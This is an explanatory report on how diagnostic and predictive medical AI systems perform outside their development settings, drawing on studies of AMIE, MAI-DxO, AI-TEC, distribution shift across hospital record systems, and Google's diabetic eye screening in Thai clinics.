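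*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. Actors played the patients. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But the doctors had to use text chat, which most of them rarely do, and the actors had learned cases with known answers.

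In 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* then tested AMIE with 100 real patients, who chatted with it before an appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and raters who didn't know the source judged its lists about as good as the doctors'. But the doctors' plans for next steps were more practical and cost-effective. Those qualities depend heavily on the clinic, and a simulated conversation contains little information about the clinic. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

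### An eye clinic in Beijing

Ophthalmologists at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital have used AI-TEC (AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic) in consultations with real patients since November 2025. AI-TEC and Agent Hospital are both connected to Tsinghua University, but there is little other evidence of a link, so AI-TEC's results are not a test of Agent Hospital's method. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research built Agent Hospital with the university's computer science department, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024). Nield (2026), in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, credits AI-TEC to a team led by a Beijing eye research institute. His account of the team's *Nature Medicine* paper does not mention Agent Hospital, and the training data he describes are eye images, not simulated patients.

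AI-TEC has agents for each stage of a visit, according to Piacente (2026) in *China crea una clínica oftalmológica gestionada por inteligencia artificial*. One organises the patient's symptoms and history beforehand, and another helps decide which examinations the patient needs. Others combine the eye data to support diagnosis and treatment decisions, and one handles follow-up. Each agent passes its information to the next, and doctors remain involved throughout.

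The image analysis did poorly at first, when the developers had trained it on almost 27,000 of the hospital's images, many of them low quality or incompletely labelled. After ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 sharp, carefully labelled images, the AUROC for identifying eye diseases rose above 0.93 and false alarms fell. Real images with bad labels can mislead a model too, so real data are not always better than invented data.

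Better accuracy did not get doctors to use the system. Use started high but then fell, and about five months after the launch, staff used AI-TEC in only 41 of 1,113 examinations in one month. Parker (2026), in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients*, attributes the low use to an interface that required too many clicks and too much typing. The team simplified the interface, and the next month staff used AI-TEC in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). Parker notes that the timing alone doesn't prove the simpler interface caused the whole increase.

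The developers also found that doctors' corrections had to reach them within days, not weeks, for the system to improve. Another difficulty was that AI-TEC starts from diseases, whereas patients arrive with symptoms such as blurry vision. Tests on simulated patients could not have revealed the problem with the clicks, because no other patients are waiting during such tests. The published figures cover accuracy and use, but the researchers argue that such a clinic should ultimately be judged by its patients' health.

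### Diagnosis with incomplete information

Language models now outperform many doctors on written exams. Xinhua's *Why can't AI serve as qualified doctors despite high test scores?* (2026) describes a German test on acute kidney injury in which 13 models averaged 90% and 123 doctors and medical students averaged 49%. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts at once, while a consultation starts with little more than the patient's complaint.

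A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 tried to reproduce this. Researchers from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham and other institutions gave 21 models 29 vignettes in stages. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then physical examination findings, then laboratory results. Medical students graded the answers at each stage. Every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far).

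*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the next step. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO started each case with a short summary and then had to ask questions and order tests. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, had the full case and revealed findings only on request.

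In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for 21 American and British doctors, according to eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*. OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% without the simulated panel, so most of the advantage came from the underlying model. The doctors also worked without reference books, search tools or colleagues. In October 2026, Microsoft published new results in *Science* that compared MAI-DxO with doctors who could look things up. The doctors got 36.1% of cases right and MAI-DxO got 83.2%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). On 325 cases from emergency departments, the doctors got 46.8% right and MAI-DxO got 80.3%.

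Much of the contrast with the staged vignettes comes from the scoring. Microsoft graded one final diagnosis, while the Boston students graded a list, which is much easier to get wrong. If a good list has five conditions and a model includes each with an independent probability of 70%, all five will appear in only 17% of its lists (0.7⁵). A grader who required a complete list would record a failure rate of 83%, although the patient's actual disease would be on the list 70% of the time.

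The tasks also differ. In the Boston study, the researchers decided what information the model received at each stage, and the model had to answer every time. MAI-DxO chose its own questions and decided when to give its final diagnosis. A system that works this way can start with a poor list of possible diagnoses and still reach the right one, provided it can get the tests it requests. The Boston result is more relevant to a clinic with no scanner and a laboratory two hours away, where the early list may be all the doctor has when deciding whether to send the patient to hospital.

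Models don't always do badly with little information, though. In another 2026 study in *Science*, researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55% of the doctors'. Accepting nearly correct answers is more lenient than requiring an adequate list, so these figures don't contradict the Boston ones either.

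Microsoft's emergency cases came from real records, but the test was partly a simulation. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that when MAI-DxO requested information missing from the record, the gatekeeper could generate a fictional answer. In real life, the answer might be that nobody had done the test. The researchers also chose patients who had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care.

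Even the reference diagnoses were uncertain. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13 of the diagnoses. If the unreviewed records had errors at the same rate, nearly one in five of their reference diagnoses would be wrong, and a system could be marked wrong for a correct diagnosis.

MAI-DxO's estimated testing costs were also lower, at between a third and a half of the doctors', according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). But the estimates used American prices. A hospital where scans are scarce and blood tests are cheap might need a different sequence of tests, because the cheapest sequence in Boston could be impossible there.

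Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly. AMIE's 100 patients, the OpenAI model's emergency cases and the database behind Microsoft's emergency cases all came from the same hospital. Good results there would not show how well these systems work with patients, records and test prices outside Boston.

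## Prediction models and clinical notes from different record systems

Training on real records avoids the problems of invented patients, but a real record reflects the hospital that produced it as well as the patient. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) describe a record x as the result of the patient's physical state z and the local practice c, which includes the tests doctors order, the codes they enter and how they take notes. They assume that the outcome y, such as death in hospital, depends only on z. But a model receives only x, so it will use any trace of c that helps it predict what happened to its training patients. At another hospital, the same trace may be absent or mean something else.

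Medical records often reflect clinicians' concerns and insurers' rules as well as the patient's condition. A blood test at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried about the patient, and a diagnosis code may be in the record because the insurer would not pay without it. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, point out that other information, including family history, drug side effects and living conditions, often appears only in the free text of a doctor's notes, where a model that reads only codes and numbers can't find it.

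### What a missing test means

Blank fields in a patient's record can also be informative. Suppose two hypothetical hospitals each admit 1,000 patients with a suspected infection. The first can measure lactate, a substance that rises in the blood when an infection is overwhelming the body, and its doctors order the test for patients who look very ill. The second has similar patients but no laboratory that can run the test.

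| | Tested | Not tested | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital: patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| First hospital: deaths | 60 (30%) | 16 (2%) | 76 (7.6%) |
| Second hospital: patients | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second hospital: deaths | 0 | 76 (7.6%) | 76 (7.6%) |

A model trained at the first hospital learns that a patient without a lactate result has a 2% risk of dying, because a missing result there means that the doctor wasn't worried. At the second hospital, it would predict 20 deaths, but 76 patients would die. It would give the sickest patients the same 2% risk as everyone else. A real model would also use the pulse, temperature and other findings, which would reduce the error, but the missing result would still lower its estimates.

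The usual correction for prevalence changes nothing here because the death rate is 7.6% in both hospitals, so the multiplier is 1. The second hospital could instead raise the predicted risk for untested patients from 2% to 7.6%, which would make the average right. But the model would still lack the information it used to tell patients apart in the first hospital, which was the lactate value and the doctor's decision to order the test.

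Developers often fill in blanks before training, for example with the median (middle) value of the patients who were tested. This can hide the problem without removing it. If the median is 2.3, every untested patient gets exactly 2.3, while few tested patients have that value, so a flexible model can learn to treat 2.3 as a sign that nobody ordered the test. Recording "not ordered" and "not available" as separate entries would be better. But the training data from the first hospital contains no "not available" entries, so developers would also have to train the model on patients from places without the test.

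### Blood pressure in two American databases

*When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of a model that failed on data from other hospitals. The model estimates the average blood pressure of intensive care patients from the rest of their records, such as heart rate, temperature and blood tests. Azam and Singh built it on 7,167 patients from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, which pools records from many hospitals. Both databases are from the United States, so the study did not test the model in another country.

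They measured success mainly by R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that the model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average)

The table shows the results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the group's average for every patient, and a negative value means they are worse. The typical error is the root mean square error, in millimetres of mercury.

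| Model | R², MIMIC-III | R², eICU | Typical error, MIMIC-III | Typical error, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 variables | 0.248 | −0.024 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 16 shared variables | 0.214 | −0.115 | 15.3 | 17.3 |

The eICU records lacked six of the 22 variables, so the researchers filled these in with medians from the Boston data. To test whether this caused the failure, they built a second model using only the 16 variables found in both databases. Its R² on eICU was even lower, so they concluded that missing variables were not the main problem.

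The figures don't quite support the comparison. The second model had a lower R² on eICU but also a smaller typical error, which is impossible on the same patients because a smaller error always gives a higher R². Either the two tests used different groups of patients, although the paper gives the same number for both, or one of the figures is wrong. It is safer to conclude only that both models failed.

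It is also unclear how badly they failed. R² compares a model's errors with those from predicting the new patients' average for everyone, and a model from elsewhere is built without that average. If the 22-variable model were as good on eICU as in Boston except that every prediction was about 10 millimetres too high, its R² would fall from 0.248 to slightly below zero, and a hospital could fix this by subtracting 10. Azam and Singh adjusted the predictions with a straight line, and R² was still no higher than 0.024. But they fitted the line to Boston patients, so the result is weak evidence of what a local adjustment would achieve.

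If the failure was more than a constant error, recording shift is a likely cause. The databases differed most in how many times a day they recorded vital signs. This could affect even the shared variables, which include how much a patient's heart rate varied during the stay. A monitor that stores a reading every few minutes catches brief spikes that a nurse's hourly entry misses, so the same patient's heart rate could look steady in one database and unsteady in the other. Azam and Singh suspect that laboratory results also contributed, but their model without those results did slightly worse on eICU (−0.049) than the full 22-variable model.

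Blank fields also affected which patients were in the evaluation. The researchers began with 5,000 eICU patients and kept the 1,060 with complete data. These may well be the patients whose doctors ordered the most tests, and a model's errors on them may differ from its errors on the other 3,940.

Tests like this one are rare even in intensive care, where monitors produce more data than anywhere else in a hospital. Azam and Singh cite a review of 572 studies of prediction models for intensive care. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) tested a model on patients from hospitals in a different place, which could be in the same country.

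### Training a model to ignore the hospital

Researchers have proposed several training methods to resist distribution shift. The simplest reweights the training patients to match the new ones. It did little for the fictional hospital's sepsis model. When Azam and Singh tried it with their 16 variables, R² on eICU was still negative (−0.141), as one would expect if the variables meant different things in the two databases.

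Zhang and Li try to remove the traces of local practice directly. Their model first condenses each record into a list of numbers, then predicts the outcome from the list. A second network tries to guess from the same list which hospital the patient was in. Training adjusts the first stage to make the prediction of the outcome better and the guess about the hospital worse:

training objective = prediction error − λ × error in guessing the hospital

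The weight λ sets how strongly the training penalizes information in the list that identifies the hospital. The training adds a further penalty if the best way to predict the outcome from the list differs between hospitals.

The researchers trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth, predicting deaths in hospital, readmissions within 30 days and sudden deterioration. With ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.865 at the three training hospitals and 0.819 at the fourth. With the new method, it was 0.867 and 0.842, so the gap shrank by nearly half. The researchers also trained a separate, simple classifier to identify the hospital from the lists, to test how much information about the hospital remained in them. It was right 72% of the time after ordinary training and 40% after the new method. The new method also brought the predicted risks at the fourth hospital closer to the observed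 rates.

The method assumes that local practice affects the record but not the outcome, which is doubtful for the outcomes chosen. A hospital that sends patients home early may have more readmissions as a result, and asthma patients with pneumonia survived in the 1997 data because of how their hospitals treated them. The method can also discard useful facts about patients. If one hospital has mostly elderly patients, age helps identify the hospital, so training will push the model to remove information about age even though it helps predict death.

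In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of this general kind. In one test, they trained models on MIMIC-III patients with public insurance (Medicare or Medicaid) and tested them on patients with private insurance. An ordinary model predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.55, while one trained on privately insured patients reached 0.71. The eight methods scored between 0.63 and 0.69. The best was the team's own, which groups patients by families of related diagnoses and subtracts what is typical of each group from the model's internal description of a patient.

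An AUROC of 0.55 is barely better than chance, and these patients had all been in the same Boston hospital, with the same laboratory, codes and note-taking habits. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so age probably explains much of the difference. The other main test compared earlier admissions with later ones in a newer version of the database. Neither test measures how a model performs when both the patients and the record system change.

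These methods can only teach a model to ignore differences that occur in its training data. In the lactate example, a model could learn not to rely on a blank field if some of its training hospitals could run the test and others couldn't. If all of them have good laboratories, a blank looks like a dependable sign of health at every hospital, and nothing in the training data would teach the model to ignore it.

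### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

When a model fails abroad, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from differences in the patients and how much from differences in the records, because both usually change together. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) used data in which the records stayed much the same. The data came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask standardised questions in many countries and measure children's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The team predicted which children between six months and five years old had anaemia from information such as their age, height, recent illnesses, mother's education and household wealth. The data covered 68,856 children in 16 countries, including Armenia and Sierra Leone. Every country used the same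 definition of anaemia, which was less than 11 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood after adjusting for altitude.

The researchers trained models on data from 15 countries and tested them on the sixteenth, repeating this for each country. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, compared with about 0.53 to 0.76 when they trained and tested within a single country. In Guatemala, one of the easiest countries to predict, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 with local training and 0.68 or 0.69 with foreign training. This drop is much smaller than in the blood pressure study, which suggests that sharing a questionnaire and a definition helps a lot, though the two studies measure success differently.

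The results across countries need to be interpreted alongside the results within each country. Models trained elsewhere did poorly in Liberia, but so did models trained on Liberian children. A local model would not have helped much there, because the survey questions contain too little information about which Liberian children are anaemic. The choice among four types of model, from simple logistic regression to a modern neural network, made less difference than the choice of country.

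Training on a single foreign country was riskier. Most pairs of countries gave an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.72, but some fell as low as 0.40. A model with an AUROC below 0.5 does worse than chance, because it more often than not ranks a healthy child as more likely to be anaemic than a child who has anaemia. Models trained on data from Armenia or Jordan transferred worst. Transfer could also work well from one country to another but badly in the opposite direction.

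Altitude is an example of a variable that can be useful in one country but not in another. In three of the four types of model, it influenced the predictions more than anything except the child's age. People who live at high altitude have more haemoglobin, so the survey's definition of anaemia corrects for height above sea level. A model trained in a mountainous country such as Bolivia partly learns this correction. In the Gambia, altitude adds very little to the predictions because nearly everyone lives close to sea level.

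Although the surveys shared a questionnaire, 53% of the children had at least one blank answer, which the team filled in with the median or the most common answer. The surveys date from 2008 to 2024, so some of the differences between countries may be due to when the data were collected. The researchers checked calibration only for models trained and tested in the same country, even though anaemia is far more common in some countries, such as Mali, than in others, such as Armenia.

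TabPFN, one of the four models, is a promising option for a country with little data of its own. It is a network that receives labelled examples together with each new case and needs no retraining. With data from fewer than about 200 local children, it ranked children better than the other three models did, and in some countries its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than that of logistic regression.

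### Clinical notes from Pakistan

Notes vary more than questionnaires because doctors choose their own words, abbreviations and order. Hasheminasab and colleagues worked with 200 notes from the Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital and Research Centre, a Pakistani hospital network with 8.2 million registered patients. Six clinicians marked every phrase that named a medical problem, test or treatment, and wrote answers to questions about the notes.

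The researchers fine-tuned four language models that other teams had trained on medical text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on public collections of American notes and another on the Pakistani notes, then tested both copies on both kinds of note. The table gives the F1 scores for finding problems, tests and treatments.

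| Model | Tuned on US, tested on US | Tuned on US, tested on Pakistan | Tuned on Pakistan, tested on Pakistan | Tuned on Pakistan, tested on US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning on local notes recovered most of the performance the models had lost. It took at most 160 notes, and perhaps only 120, since the paper describes the split between training and testing in two different ways. The models tuned in Pakistan then did badly on American notes. Those copies had never been fine-tuned for the task on American notes, so the poor results don't show that local tuning erased earlier training. But each copy did well only on the kind of note it was tuned on, so the problem can't simply be that Pakistani notes are harder to read.

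Question answering showed the same pattern, with larger drops. The team scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the clinicians' answer. Models tuned on American notes scored 0.93 to 0.95 in the United States and 0.29 to 0.60 in Pakistan. Local tuning raised the Pakistani scores to 0.79 to 0.90. Correct answers score lower under this method if they are worded differently, so some of the drop may reflect style.

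Some of the drop in the models' ability to find phrases may also come from differences in how annotators labeled the notes. One annotator might mark "severe chest pain" as the problem and another only "chest pain", or leave out a symptom mentioned in passing. The published precision and recall suggest such a difference. Each of the models tuned in America marked about a fifth more phrases in Pakistani notes than the clinicians had, while each of the models tuned in Pakistan marked between 7% and 16% fewer phrases in American notes than the American annotators had. If the two groups of annotators followed different conventions, fine-tuning partly taught the models what the Pakistani clinicians wanted marked, which is useful but different from learning to interpret their notes better.

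The team also tested GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, without fine-tuning it. Its F1 score was higher on the Pakistani notes (0.91) than on the American ones (0.77). The 0.91 can't be safely compared with the locally tuned models' scores, which are all lower, because the researchers probably calculated GPT-3.5's scores differently. Its recall equals its accuracy in all four tests of finding phrases, while the other models' recall and accuracy are far apart. In question answering, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 on the Pakistani notes, below all four tuned models.

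All of these models are old and small by the standards of 2026. The largest of the four fine-tuned ones has 354 million parameters. A current model might work well on Pakistani notes with no local training, or with a few examples in the prompt, but a hospital would still need its own labelled notes to check. Labelling takes more effort than training. Fine-tuning a model to find problems, tests and treatments took a little over an hour on one rented processor, while labelling the notes took six clinicians away from other work.

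### A model pretrained on Taiwanese records

The best evidence that a model can work across record systems comes from *Intercept Cancer* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents CATCH-FM, a model that estimates a patient's cancer risk from past diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. The researchers pretrained it on the records of about three million people in Taiwan's national health insurance database, covering 1996 to 2013. Each record was a long sequence of codes, and during pretraining the model learned to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict particular cancers a year ahead.

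In Taiwan, the largest version identified 74% of the patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and correctly cleared 99% of the others. More than half of the diagnosed patients had already had cancer, which made them easier to identify. Among those with no earlier cancer, the model identified 58%.

The team then applied the model to patients from Stanford Medicine in California, whose records use different codes. The Taiwanese records use ICD-9, an international list of diagnosis codes, and Taiwan's own insurance codes for drugs and procedures. Stanford mostly uses SNOMED for diagnoses, RxNorm for drugs and CPT for procedures. A model trained on ICD-9 codes, where 250 means diabetes, cannot use the SNOMED number for the same disease.

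Code alignment translates one set of codes into another. Official tables gave a direct equivalent for 38% of the Stanford codes. For the other 62%, software chose the Taiwanese code whose written description was closest in meaning. A Stanford prescription for amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, might become the Taiwanese code for Norvasc, a brand of the same drug. Many matches were looser. The average similarity between a Stanford code and its best match was 84%, with 100% meaning identical descriptions.

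After alignment, the researchers fine-tuned the Taiwanese model on Stanford patients, using from one to 128 with pancreatic cancer and the same number without. They compared it with CLMBR, a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. One of their measures was AUPRC, which summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct as it finds more of the cases, and so suits rare diseases better than AUROC. The Taiwanese model had the best AUPRC at every number of local patients. It also had the best AUROC with up to 64 cancer patients, and was a close second with 128.

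This is evidence against the view that models have to be trained where they will be used. Millions of roughly translated records from another health system were at least as useful for this task as millions of local ones. The advantage came partly from size, since the largest Taiwanese model has 2.4 billion parameters and CLMBR has about 140 million. A version of the Taiwanese model close to CLMBR's size had a higher AUPRC than CLMBR but a lower AUROC. CLMBR was also a weak baseline here, since on pancreatic cancer it had not outperformed far simpler models that only count codes.

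The result is also consistent with the blood pressure study. Azam and Singh gave their model no examples from the new hospitals and scored it on the exact values it predicted, so a constant error made its score much worse. Sun and colleagues provided local examples and measured only how well the model ranked patients, which a constant error would not affect. The model's predicted risks at Stanford would probably still need correcting for prevalence, because half of the patients used for fine-tuning had cancer.

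Alignment also doesn't change how doctors use the codes. If doctors in one country enter a diabetes code to justify a blood test, and doctors elsewhere enter it only after a positive test, even a perfect translation will treat the two groups of patients as alike. The team tested the transfer on one cancer at one American centre, so it is unknown how much such differences would matter elsewhere.

Stanford is also an easy place to transfer CATCH-FM in one important respect, because it has kept detailed electronic records for decades and the model uses up to five years of a patient's history. A clinic that began keeping electronic records last year could translate every code correctly and still have very little history to give the model. It might also need a long time to collect even a few confirmed cases of pancreatic cancer for fine-tuning.

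## Google's diabetic eye screening system in Thai clinics

Eye photographs avoid some of these difficulties because they have no codes to translate and a clinic can use them without years of earlier records. But their quality depends on the camera, the lighting and the person taking them. Google learned how much these factors matter after it brought an eye screening system with excellent test results to Thai clinics at the end of 2018.

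### From photograph to referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and in the most advanced (proliferative) stage, fragile new vessels grow. Diabetes can also cause swelling at the centre of the retina, called diabetic macular oedema. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Laser treatment and injections make blindness much less likely.

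Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer some of them to an ophthalmologist (eye doctor). The usual scale for diabetic eye disease has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Patients normally need a referral if they have moderate or worse disease, or macular oedema. The narrower category of "sight-threatening" disease covers only severe disease, proliferative disease and macular oedema.

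Google trained a neural network to do the grading. It learned from over 128,000 photographs that a panel of ophthalmologists had graded, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026). The photographs came from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from Indian hospitals. As in the skin lesion example, the labels were doctors' judgments of the photographs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) described Google's work on better labels and announced a new partner in Thailand.

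The model seemed about as accurate on photographs from Thailand as on those from the United States and France. In 2016, at the more sensitive of two settings, its sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 97.5% on American photographs and 96.1% on French ones, with specificities of 93.4% and 93.9%. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) then tested it on archived photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. For moderate or worse disease, its sensitivity was 96.9% and its specificity 95.6%.

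The Thai test covered only the 25,326 photographs that were clear enough to grade. Brant and colleagues seem to put the study's full set at 29,985. If so, the test left out about 16% of the photographs, though not necessarily all because of poor quality.

### Eye screening in Thailand before the system

Thailand's shortage of eye specialists gave it good reason to want help with grading. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retina specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok. Most of the patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

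The health ministry had started a free national screening programme in 2013, aiming to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (2020) explains that staff photographed each eye without drops to widen the pupil, and that trained graders in each region decided who needed a referral. Skipping the drops saves time, but a narrow pupil lets in less light. The programme's cameras also varied. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) lists resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

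In the clinics that Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, a nurse looked at the eye photographs first. Most nurses could recognise disease but not judge its severity. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the results typically came back one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually waited days for an answer. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

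### Eleven clinics over eight months

Over eight months, Beede and her co-authors visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, watching and interviewing the nurses who screened patients. Another team was measuring the system's accuracy meanwhile. The fieldwork had no comparison group and couldn't show whether the system benefited patients' eyesight, but it could reveal problems that an accuracy test would miss. Several of the researchers worked for Google, which had little to gain from publicising those problems.

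The biggest problem was that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as ungradable. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) explains that Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any below a certain standard. Thai nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The resulting drop in image quality is a form of recording shift, since the same eye gives a usable photograph in a dark room and a murky one in a bright corridor. An experienced clinician can often allow for a blur or a dark patch, but the system applied a fixed standard.

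Rejecting a doubtful photograph is a sensible precaution, because a dark area could hide a leaking vessel. But under the original study rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This could be a serious burden for someone who had no car or who lost pay by missing work. Nurses found these referrals especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph.

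Slow internet connections also caused delays at several clinics, because the system sent each photograph over the internet for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. That is an average of 12 minutes each, much slower than the clinics were used to. As at the eye clinic in Beijing, the model had to fit into a busy working day as well as be accurate.

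To get around these problems, some nurses retook rejected photographs and some tried editing them. Editing is risky because a brighter picture might pass the quality check without showing any more of the retina. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses also discouraged patients from joining the study because following up on an on-the-spot referral could take time and money. If those patients lived furthest away, the study would have underestimated the hardship the referrals caused.

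The system also had advantages for the nurses. Some hoped to learn from its grades, and others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their opinions. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. When the software worked well, nurses could immediately refer patients with clear signs of disease. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

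Google changed the study rules in response to what the researchers saw. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without changing the model.

### The nine-site accuracy study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reported the system's accuracy in live use. Nine primary care sites used it to screen 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its recommendation during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard. The researchers then compared the software's and the regional specialists' assessments with those of a separate panel of retina specialists.

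| Sight-threatening disease | System | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system missed about 9 in every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, while the specialists missed about 15. It seems to have lost little accuracy in live use. On archived photographs of Thai patients whom the national programme had screened twice, two years apart, its sensitivity had been 95.0% for the first round and 90.1% for the second.

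The comparison with the Thai specialists is less certain than it looks because the panel consisted of three American specialists, as Yuan and Lee (2022) note in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. If Thai and American doctors draw the line between moderate and severe disease in different places, some of the Thai specialists' "misses" were differences of opinion. This would favour the system if the doctors who labelled its training photographs judged more like the panel than the Thai specialists did. The study also excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed, so its results don't apply to the hardest patients to screen.

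Yuan and Lee accepted that the system was accurate but called its other benefits "implied but unproven". Nobody had shown that an immediate result made patients more likely to attend their referral, or that the software saved money. The Thai programme normally relied on trained graders who were not retina specialists, so the study's safeguard might be hard to reproduce across the country. Even a correct referral doesn't help a patient if the nearest hospital has no appointments.

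### What rejected photographs do to the workload

Sensitivity and specificity normally cover only the photographs that the system grades. A developer can therefore improve both by making the quality check stricter, as long as it rejects the photographs the model would most often get wrong. This would leave more patients without a result and would not improve the model itself.

To see the effect, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sight-threatening disease, and that the system has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 95% on the photographs it grades. It rejects 21% of photographs, equally often for sick and healthy patients. These figures are close to what Brant and colleagues found in India. Their ophthalmologists could not grade 13% of the photographs, so in the last column a specialist looks at the 210 rejected ones, grades 80 of them correctly and refers the other 130 patients.

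| | No photographs rejected | 21% rejected, all referred | Specialist checks rejected photographs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the system grades | 1,000 | 790 | 790 |
| Sick patients it flags | 96 | 76 | 76 |
| Healthy patients it flags | 45 | 36 | 36 |
| Sick patients the specialist finds | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Patients referred without a grade | 0 | 210 | 130 |
| All referrals | 141 | 322 | 250 |
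| Referred patients who are sick | 96 (68%) | 97 (30%) | 97 (39%) |
| Sick patients not referred | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The system is equally accurate in all three columns on the photographs it grades. But rejecting a fifth of all photographs more than doubles the number of patients the hospital must see, and fewer than a third of those patients have sight-threatening disease. Having a specialist check the 210 rejected photographs first, as Google did after the fieldwork, avoids 72 trips to the hospital.

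If Thailand met its 60% target, it would screen about 2.7 million people. At the rates in the middle column, those screenings would produce about 870,000 referrals, an average of 580 for every ophthalmologist in the country. Without rejections, there would be about 250 each. Many ophthalmologists outside Bangkok would have far more than the average.

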